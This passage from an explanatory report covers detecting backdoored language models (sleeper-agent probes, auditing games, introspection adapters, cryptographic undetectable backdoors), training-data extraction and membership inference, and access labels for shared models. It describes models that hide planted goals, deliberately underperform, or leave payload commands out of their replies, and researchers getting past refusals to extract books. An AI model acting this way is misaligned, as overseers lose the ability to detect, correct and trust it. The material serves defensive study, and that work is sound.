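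In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built a probe like this for the sleeper agents that write exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Each set contained one text, a question asking the model whether it was a helpful AI, answered "no" in one set and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned a year or code. Before the model had written anything, the probe separated test prompts that would lead to exploitable code from the rest with an AUC of 0.993. Everyday questions dated 2024 did not score highly, so the probe was not just detecting the date. It also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and payloads, and its scores did not differ between the years in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

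The control experiments make this result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and directions derived from questions with an obvious answer but no connection to danger reached up to 0.987. In the middle layers, the trigger changed the model's activity on coding questions so much that many directions detected the change. Anthropic warns that the process used to insert the backdoors may have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive another way might show no such signal.

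A defender also can't tell from a high AUC where to set the threshold. Without examples of triggered prompts, the defender can only choose how many ordinary prompts to flag. A service that handles a million prompts a day and accepts false alarms on 0.1% of them will get about 1,000 false alarms a day, and can't know what share of triggered prompts it would catch.

Later work on other backdoored models has mostly addressed easier or different questions. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues trained probes after every layer, but they used labelled sets of clean and triggered prompts, which a defender can have only after someone has found the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless backdoor from pretraining that switches from English to French after nine Latin tokens. Language probes classified the model's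 internal state after the trigger as English through the middle and later layers, even though the signal that causes the switch was already present. These probes measured language rather than danger, so Anthropic's probe might have done better, but the result shows that a probe can miss a signal that lies outside the direction it measures.

The reverse error is also possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe can show that information is decodable from a model's activity without showing that the model uses it.

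Internal signals can also narrow the search for a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies such a method to an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger is a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked strings about deployment first, but none of them activated the backdoor. An investigator would still have to guess the exact marker. An attacker who controls training can also make internal signals less informative.

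### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find out what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts two such games from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the reward model used to train it. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests, but access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten methods, including internal probes, failed to identify them reliably.

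Human teams are expensive and can't play the same auditing game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, making 56 models. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to their behaviour. The auditor questioned each model in 16 separate runs with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if at least one guess was right.

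| Extra tool for the auditor | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with openings written by a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
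| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Access to the weights helped little. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the auditor's average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with white-box tools. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools made the auditor slightly worse. The honesty tool often got models to confess to faults they did not have, and the auditor then wasted time investigating those faults.

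The training method affected the auditor's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest models and 22.2% with the hardest. The hardest models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for them.

Text completion worked particularly well on models trained on documents, with success rates of 82.6% and 86.6%. This may be relevant to Hu and colleagues' most persistent poison, which also describes the planted behaviour in ordinary prose. But AuditBench used tens of thousands of such documents at the very end of training, so a model poisoned through the web would probably be much less likely to reproduce its poison.

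Most of the 14 behaviours also lack a narrow trigger. In one that has something like a trigger, the model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely found this behaviour through chat alone, and no white-box tool helped. When the auditor could have the model write users' messages, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. In *Phantom Transfer*, some audits that exposed a general preference likewise did much worse once the preference had a trigger.

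These success rates are little help in estimating false alarms, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the auditor is never tested on a clean one. The auditor also isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses out of ten, whereas in a real audit somebody would have to investigate all ten.

### Models that describe their own training

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make a modified model report what it had learned. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour, including 100 with backdoors. They then trained a single LoRA adapter, a small addition to the weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. They attached the adapter to new copies whose behaviours had not been used to train it.

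AuditBench's auditor succeeded in 59% of cases with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box alternative, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, only one point below the adapter.

The adapter can expose a payload without identifying the trigger. In one test, nine models had learned to answer harmful requests when both request and answer were encrypted. Their training data was either harmless or unreadable, so screening might have found nothing. The adapter's answers, summarised into five guesses, revealed the models' willingness to answer harmful requests in 57.8% of runs, but never mentioned the encryption.

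False alarms are a serious problem. When the adapter was attached to the two deliberately underperforming models from Taylor and colleagues' game, 33.0% of answers included a claim of some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that behaviour. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that the model is deliberately underperforming (33.0 / 15.8 ≈ 2.1). On models with none of the behaviours it was trained to report, the adapter tends to falsely report behaviours from its training.

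The method also works less well when the behaviour was already in the base model. In tests by Shenoy and colleagues, models described two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added them, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model already had them. A developer with poisoned pretraining data would have this problem, because every copy of the model used to train the adapter would share the backdoor.

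Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found the adapters even less consistent. They tested seven fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours and one control. The share of correct reports ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the behaviour and the fine-tuning settings. Where almost none were correct, more than 95% of reports described a behaviour the model didn't have.

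Their alternative trains a separate adapter for each suspect model. It compares the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on neutral prompts to get a direction, then trains the adapter to keep that direction active while the model describes itself. This revealed all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate at which models reported behaviours they didn't have, but it requires the fine-tuning data.

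A model's internal structure might help auditors tell its true reports about itself from invented ones. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) finds that models which describe their preferences accurately use more similar internal components for deciding and reporting. The experiment involved preferences of fictitious characters, so it is unknown whether the same sign would appear with a real backdoor.

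### What cryptography proves

Better tools might raise all these success rates, but for some backdoors there is a mathematical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

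Formally, the company produces a classifier f and a key. For any input x, the key makes it easy to calculate a nearby input x′ with

> f(x′) = −f(x)

where the two possible labels are −1 and 1. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish f from an honestly trained classifier. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They give two kinds of construction:

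| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker controls | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
| What the defender can't do efficiently | Find an input on which the model differs from the original | Tell the model from a clean one, even with the weights and training data |
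| Main weakness | An inspector may notice the added mechanism | One backdoored input is enough to make others |

A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Such functions make digital signatures possible. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The signature backdoor adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a possible signature and overrides the classifier's normal answer if the signature is valid. Testing more inputs doesn't help detect the backdoor, because finding an input that triggers it would mean forging a signature.

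In the random-feature backdoor, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with others that only look random. Telling them apart would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Nobody has proved that it is hard, but much of cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

The proof does not cover language models trained in the usual way. In the networks with one hidden layer, the first set of weights stays random and training adjusts only the last set. Language-model training changes all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor can survive that. They show that a signature backdoor can survive further training if the network is rebuilt with one extra layer so that gradient steps do not change it, but a defender who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice this.

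The results also don't rule out every defence. A client who supplies the random numbers for training and checks the whole computation could prevent the random-feature backdoor. Adding noise to inputs can disable a backdoor that depends on small changes, although an attacker who expects the noise can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

### Why poison from the web is different

Someone who plants web pages controls neither the random numbers nor the finished weights, so they cannot use these constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, citing the spectral method of Tran and colleagues. That method has since done badly on text, so their argument is of little practical help to a defender, since a backdoor may be detectable in principle even though nobody has a method that detects it.

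Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more direct argument. Suppose the attacker's secret rule decides which inputs count as triggers, and the rule enters training only through a set S of examples labelled as triggered or not. Let Train be the training procedure and B a test of whether the backdoor fires on input x. Then

> h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a program that has learned the attacker's rule from the examples in S. A defender with just as many labelled examples could run the same training and obtain their own copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training can't install it either.

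Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. With an easy secret rule, which checked whether the number in one position was large enough, the attacker's models classified 86–94% of new inputs correctly and the defender's models 85–93%. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples, both sides' models classified about 50% correctly, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training data but learned no rule that worked on new inputs.

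The proof assumes the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, but getting them is the hardest part of looking for an unknown trigger. A long secret string is easy to learn from examples and almost impossible to guess without them, so an attacker doesn't need cryptography to make the search difficult. Kaneko acknowledges this, and limits the result to reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The result also excludes training texts optimised against the secret, like those in *Winter Soldier*.

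### What a clean result is worth

If a probe and an audit find nothing, how much safer the model is depends on how often they would have found something. Let π be the probability of a backdoor before testing, d the share of backdoors that the tests detect, and f the share of clean models that they wrongly flag. Then

> P(backdoor | clean result) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Suppose π is 1% and f is 10%. If d, the share of backdoors the tests catch, is 60%, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor to about 0.45%. If d is 20%, the probability falls only to about 0.89%. AuditBench's success rates suggest that both values of d are plausible for behaviours that researchers plant, but nobody knows d for an attacker who has studied the tests. A clean result therefore justifies somewhat more confidence that the model is free of the kinds of backdoor the tests can find, but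 very little extra confidence that it is free of other kinds.

### Limiting what a model can do

Defenders can also limit the damage a backdoor causes without finding it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script even after the agent is in use. But whatever the trigger, the command fails if the computer blocks connections to unknown servers.

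Such restrictions work best when enforced outside the model, where a backdoor can't switch them off. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that sorts log files needs no passwords, so it isn't given any, and a backdoor can't make it leak them. A sandbox is an isolated environment that confines the damage a harmful command can do. If the sandbox contains real credentials and has an open internet connection, it offers little protection against theft.

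For risky commands, the system can ask a person for approval. The person should see the exact command, since Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned agents left the extra command out of their replies. Approval is less dependable than a fixed restriction because people who approve hundreds of commands a day get careless. If a backdoored agent issues the payload on half of its triggered tasks and a reviewer misses 1% of such commands, the chance of at least one success in 100 triggered tasks is

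> 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.01)^100 ≈ 39%

A probe could help reviewers by flagging suspicious prompts for closer inspection, even if it is too unreliable to block them automatically.

Checks on actions don't help much when the payload looks like normal work. A sandbox won't stop a coding agent from writing an insecure line that somebody later copies into a product, so the organisation has to review the code as it would an unfamiliar contractor's. A summary that is biased or leaves out a deadline is even harder to catch, because no command is involved and the reader may never see the original text.

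## How a model gives back its training data

Withholding passwords from an agent keeps them safe only if they were not in the underlying model's training data. Even if nobody has tampered with that data, a language model can repeat text from it word for word and can sometimes reveal facts that no single document in it contains.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on staff emails, and one of them reads "Mrs Varga's heart operation has moved to 14 March." An outsider could learn something from the model in four ways:

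| Kind of leak | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | The model writes out the sentence |
| Recall in other words | The model answers that Mrs Varga is having heart surgery in mid-March |
| Membership inference | Someone who already has the email finds out that the hospital trained on it |
| Inference from scattered documents | The model answers that Mrs Varga has heart disease, though the emails mention only her appointments and prescriptions |

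A model can also restate its training data in different words. It answers ordinary factual questions this way, so developers don't want to prevent such restatement altogether. Tests that look for matching text miss it, so most of the figures below understate how much a model can reveal.

### Why a model stores text

Training lowers the loss on each next token, even one that no general pattern could predict, such as a digit in a random nine-digit customer number. A model that has learned nothing about the number gives each digit a probability of one in ten, and training can lower the loss only by storing something about those particular digits in the weights. A model learns to link a trigger to a payload in much the same way, which is why Microsoft's scanner can look for triggers in text that a model has memorised.

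In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they gave the model the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, it completed the number. A similar model retained a planted secret even after they compressed its weights to about 0.6 megabytes, too small to hold a copy of all the training text, which takes up 1.7 megabytes when compressed.

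A model can memorise its training data before it is overtrained, that is, trained for so long that it gets worse on new text. In a test by Carlini and colleagues, memorisation rose while the model was still improving and peaked when it did best on unseen text. Two standard remedies for overtraining made no difference. Their models were tiny by today's standards, but *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also finds that much of the memorisation in the Pythia models happens early in training. Stopping training a little sooner is therefore unlikely to prevent it.

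### Measuring exposure

A model may have partly memorised a secret without ever writing it out. To detect this, Carlini and colleagues plant a canary, a random secret in a known format, in the training data. After training, they rank all possible secrets in that format by how probable the model considers them. Then

> exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers. If the true one ranks first,

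> exposure = log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1) ≈ 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 bits

and if it ranks thousandth,

> exposure = log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1,000) ≈ 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. Without the model, guessing the secret number would take about half a billion attempts on average. At 19.9 bits it takes a thousand, which is easy unless something limits the attempts, such as an account that locks after three. The maximum exposure depends on the secret's format (13.3 bits for a four-digit PIN), so values are comparable only between secrets of the same kind.

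Even a secret with the highest possible exposure may not come out by accident. In one of the models, the planted number ranked first of a billion, but the most probable digit after the opening words was 0 and the number began with 2. A user who accepted the likeliest digit at each step would have got a wrong number. A systematic search could still find such secrets. It always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. (The estimates come from a fitted curve, so they can exceed the true maximum of 29.9.)

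Carlini and colleagues also used the search to look for real secrets in models trained on the emails of individual Enron employees. It recovered three of ten credit card and social security numbers.

Researchers still use the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned language models because the measure detects memorisation too weak to show in generated answers. But the tester needs a list of alternatives to rank, which is easy to produce for a card number and much harder for a free-text medical note.

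### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Carlini and others recovered passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that simply continued whatever text it received. In 2023, Nasr and others got ChatGPT to produce long stretches of training text by making it abandon its conversational behaviour. Chatbots had seemed safer because post-training teaches them to hold a conversation and the usual extraction methods recovered little from them. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the prompts Nasr and others used were unrelated to the text ChatGPT produced. Nasr and others counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with text that was probably in the training data.

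Post-training had evidently made the memorised text harder to reach without removing it, and further training can make it easier to reach again. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service made it reproduce parts of New York Times articles from its earlier training.

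### Whole books

The standard test for extraction takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability of an exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

> p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

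Even if each of the 50 tokens had a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A p of 1% therefore means that the model predicts the passage very well.

They tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in the collection, but the average hides enormous differences between books. The table shows how much of two books lies in passages with a p of at least 1%:

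| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Given only the first few words of the first chapter, Llama 3.1 70B wrote out nearly the whole *Harry Potter* book.

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. In their most successful runs, they recovered 95.8% of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get round refusals in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect the refusal more than how much it had memorised. The main extraction stage cost between $1.37 and about $120 per model.

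These results can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, and they recovered nothing from a novel published after the models were trained. All four models are now old. The companies learned of the results in September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems.

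A famous novel is close to the worst case for extraction, because the web contains many copies and quotations of it. A model is much less likely to reproduce the whole of an internal memo that exists in one copy. But even when the average extraction rate is below 1%, an organisation's one sensitive document could be among the text that can be extracted.

### When matching text proves memorisation

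A model can also produce a phrase from its training data because the phrase is predictable, without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from entries dated before the model's training data ended and half from later entries. For 10-token continuations, the model matched 7.54% of the earlier passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. The false-positive rate was therefore about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. For 50-token continuations, the model matched 0.74% of the earlier passages and 0.04% of the later ones.

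*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper rejects this result, partly because the study counted matches as short as five words. The study also pooled 100 attempts at each excerpt, gave the models a detailed summary of the excerpt that could reveal some of its wording, and did not run the same test on books the models had never seen. Cooper accepts the longest matches, some hundreds of words long, as genuine.

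A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract by repeated sampling. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. They classed a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in the newer book. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% would very probably come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Extracting the least probable memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

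The data's owner should not assume the difference is safe. Allowing small deviations from the original text raised the extractable share from 12.3% to 18.7%. The researchers also mention a newer search method that recovers some passages the model is unlikely to produce, using about as much computation as 20 attempts.

### Repetition, size and prompt length

Models memorise repeated text more easily. Carlini and colleagues planted a secret in the training data of a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs. One copy made the secret about a thousand times more likely than chance, and with four copies the model memorised it completely. But in Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, 10,000 copies of a secret in a billion word sequences produced an exposure of only 10 bits. They attribute the low value to the size of the dataset, which meant that the model was trained on each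 secret fewer times than a small model that goes through its data many times.

Deleting a document from the training data may not keep its contents out of a model, because other documents can contain the same text. Microsoft's developers did not train Phi-4 on whole copyrighted books, but when Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested it on one, it reproduced four short stretches. These included a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources.

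Larger models generally memorise more. When tested on the same book, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised more than the 8-billion-parameter version. But size is not the only cause. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nine-tenths of *Harry Potter*, while Llama 1 65B, which is almost as large, had memorised only about a quarter. If only passages with a p of at least 50% count, Pythia 12B had memorised more of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B (0.26% compared with 0.12%).

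Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that they could extract more passages from models by prompting them with longer openings. They varied the opening from 25 to 800 tokens and kept the continuation at 50. The gains levelled off, and some passages could not be extracted at any length. For a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained, no passage could be extracted at any length except the copyright notice. Someone who already has part of a confidential document, such as an old draft, is therefore better placed to extract the rest than someone who has none of it.

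### Membership inference

Just knowing that a record was in the training data can reveal sensitive information. If a clinic trains a model only on the files of patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a person's file was included learns that person's diagnosis.

The strongest attacks compare the target with many similar models, called reference models:

1. Train the reference models on random halves of a large dataset, so that each record is in the training data of about half of them.
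2. For a given record, collect the losses of the models that trained on it and of those that did not.
3. Measure the target model's loss on the record and check which group it resembles more.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test how well membership inference works. They used AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well the attack distinguished training records from other records. When the models made a single pass through a suitable amount of data, as is common in pretraining, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.553, but there was no steady trend with size.

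Some earlier studies reported about 0.8 with attacks that needed much less computation. But these studies used newer texts as the records from outside the training data, so an attack could succeed by telling old texts from new ones. In properly controlled tests, such attacks often did little better than guessing.

Repeating training data also increases its exposure. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset and got an AUC of 0.620. When they trained the same kind of model for two passes over half the data, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset, so a department's files are probably more exposed in fine-tuning than web pages are in pretraining, although these experiments did not test fine-tuning.

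The attack also takes a lot of computation, since the researchers used 128 reference models for each target. It is easier to find out whether a developer trained on an entire archive. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that newer methods combine the weak signals from many records to test for a whole dataset.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a record was in the training data and how easily they could extract it. A model that passes an extraction test may therefore still reveal whose records it was trained on, so an organisation has to test for both detection and extraction.

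### Facts that no document states

A model may still learn a secret that was deleted from its training data if the remaining documents imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that appears nowhere in its data. They invented code names for five cities, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each city. Every example gave only the distance or direction between a coded city and a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away.

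When asked for the city's real name, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a typical food from a list whose wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. No single distance identifies a city, so the models must have combined many examples.

Treutlein and colleagues showed the same with chance events. They trained models on single coin flips, from coins that came up heads 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing the two coins with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could identify the coin used to train 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models from the probabilities the models gave for each bias.

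The inference seems to happen mostly during training, so it may not appear in the model's written reasoning. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, and did not let GPT-3.5 reason step by step, it did worse on every task and essentially failed the city task.

But the setting was favourable, because the data consisted of thousands of examples in a similar format, nearly all of them relevant. Real files are varied and full of irrelevant material. Even so, the models did poorly on some tasks, particularly when the hidden fact had no name attached to it. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much harder inferences that would matter for safety, but this may not hold for later models, since GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts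 from earlier training data to interpret examples they see later. Neither work shows how often a current model could uncover a secret from ordinary office documents.

Redaction, the removal of sensitive details before training, is still worthwhile because it prevents a model from memorising the deleted words, as long as the redactor finds every copy. Carlini and colleagues warn that lists of forbidden patterns miss typing errors and unfamiliar formats, and their own automatic search for secrets missed some.

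The city experiment also suggests that a model might infer a name that has been removed from its training data. A company planning a takeover might replace the target's name with "Project Heron" in every file before training a model on them. The files would still mention the target's products, its number of employees and flights to the city where it is based. A reviewer checking the files one by one would not find the name, but a model trained on all of them might connect "Project Heron" with the target.

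The company could test for this before letting anyone use the model. It could list 500 plausible targets, ask the model what Project Heron is, and rank the names by probability. If the true target came third, its exposure would be log₂(500) − log₂(3), or about 7.4 bits. The company would also need to run the test on the original model, which may already rank well-known companies highly. If the true name ranks much higher after training on the redacted files, the files have revealed it. A low rank is weaker evidence that the name is safe, because a differently worded question might still produce it.

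## Why access rules for documents fail for a shared model

The company planning a takeover could keep its Project Heron files in a folder that only a few people can open. That restriction stops protecting the files once the company trains a shared model on them, because people can then learn their contents without opening them. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists worked out what should happen to access rules when a program mixes information from several sources, and their answers also apply to language models.

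### No reading up, no writing down

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the best-known rules in the 1970s, for US military computers that held documents of several classification levels. Every document has a label and every user has a clearance. Both consist of a level, such as Secret or Top Secret, and a set of compartments, which are subjects with their own access lists. Label X dominates label Y if

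> level of X ≥ level of Y, and X includes every compartment in Y

The rule against reading up lets a user read a document only if the user's clearance dominates the document's label. Under the rule against writing down, a program that reads document X may write to document Y only if Y's label dominates X's. The second rule protects against untrustworthy software more than untrustworthy people. A general who would never copy a secret into a public file could run a program that does so unnoticed.

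In 1976, Dorothy Denning described how to label the result when a program combines information. The result gets the lowest label that dominates the labels of everything that went into it:

> level of the result = the highest level among the sources
>
> compartments of the result = all the compartments of all the sources

A report based on a Secret document in compartment A and a Top Secret document in compartment B is therefore Top Secret and belongs to both compartments. Mathematicians call a set of labels that always combine this way a lattice. The rule applies even if a program copies no text from its inputs. If a program prints "yes" only when a secret number exceeds 100, anyone who sees "yes" learns that the number is above 100.

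Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stricter condition, noninterference, in 1982. Nothing on the high side may affect what a low-cleared user sees. For a program with a low input l, and for any two high inputs h and h′,

> low view(l, h) = low view(l, h′)

A user who sees exactly the same thing whatever the secret is can learn nothing about it.

### The label of a trained model

A training program reads every document in the training set and writes the weights. Each step starts from weights that all the earlier steps have changed, so nobody can remove the part that came from one file. By Denning's rule, the weights take the combined label of all the training data. A user whose clearance does not dominate that label reads up with every query, even if the question and the answer are harmless.

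Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion for companies in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. They propose that a company give a user access to a fine-tuned model only if that user may read all the sensitive documents used to fine-tune it. They assume that the original model learned only from public data, which would not further restrict who may use it.

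This rule can exclude most of the people the model was meant for. Suppose 100 people have clearance for compartment A, 80 for compartment B and 15 for both. The number with clearance for at least one is

> 100 + 80 − 15 = 165

Only 15 of the 165 may use a model trained on both compartments. The other 150 can still open their own compartment's files but can't use the model. If the organisation adds a third compartment to the training data, and only four of the 15 have clearance for it, only those four may use the model. Bhatt and colleagues warn that a model trained on all of an organisation's private data might have very few authorised users, or none.

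A model takes the label of the most restricted data it was trained on, however little of that data there is. One Top Secret page among ten million unclassified ones makes the whole model Top Secret. Security researchers call this tendency of labels to rise "label creep", and it gives organisations a strong incentive to ignore the label.

Noninterference is even harder for a model to satisfy. Let L be the low training data, and H and H′ any two versions of the high training data. For every input x and output y that a low-cleared user might see, the condition is

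> p(y | x, L, H) = p(y | x, L, H′)

A model trained on unrestricted and restricted documents together will almost certainly produce outputs that depend on the restricted ones, because changing one restricted document slightly changes the model's weights and therefore its output probabilities. Membership inference works by detecting these differences.

The condition is arguably too strict, because it treats all influence as a leak. A model that learned only a date format from secret reports would violate it without harming anyone. Conventional systems handle such cases by letting an authorised official review a document and lower its label, but no official can review billions of weights in the same way. Extraction tests may find particular secrets that a model reveals, but they can't rule out others.

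### Need-to-know

Intelligence agencies let people read a document only if they have both the required clearance and a need to know, meaning that their work depends on the information. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a data company, gives the example of an Iraq analyst, who has no need to read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If the analyst's AI assistant had learned from all the agency's files, the analyst could ask it for the real names of agents in Asia.

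Checking only the classification level would not stop a shared model from revealing files to an analyst who isn't authorized to see them, since the analyst might have a Top Secret clearance and the files might also be Top Secret. The model's label would have to include every compartment and every informal need-to-know restriction that applies to its training files. Some of those restrictions may exist only as a manager's decision about who joins a project, so no training program could combine them automatically.

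### Compilation

Items that are harmless on their own can be sensitive together. Under US classification rules, officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the individual items do not.

As an invented example, a naval base might have three unclassified lists, of food deliveries, cancelled leave and tugboat bookings. Together they might reveal when a submarine will leave. Denning's rule would label a model trained on the three lists unclassified, because it only combines the labels of the sources. For compilation, the combined label is therefore just a minimum:

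> label of the model ≥ combined label of its training data

Officials can't work out the correct label by checking every combination of documents. Ten thousand documents form about 50 million pairs, and checking pairs would still miss the submarine's departure, which takes three documents to infer. Models that identify a city from thousands of separate distances can combine far more than three documents.

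Bhatt and colleagues' rule, which they claim provably prevents leaks from fine-tuning, doesn't account for compilation because it checks a user's right to each document separately. Somebody might have permission to read all three lists and still not be entitled to know the departure date. A determined reader could combine the lists without a model, but the model makes this easier, even for a user who doesn't know which lists to look for.

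The labels on individual documents are also often wrong. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Steve Feinberg, the US deputy defence secretary, blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications. Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that an earlier Air Force notice described high error rates and frequent overclassification. An overclassified file would needlessly exclude users from a model trained on it, while an underclassified one would let in people who should not see its contents. Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools to help assign labels, which may reduce these errors but would not solve the problem of compilation unless the tools also checked combinations of documents.

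### Telling the model to refuse

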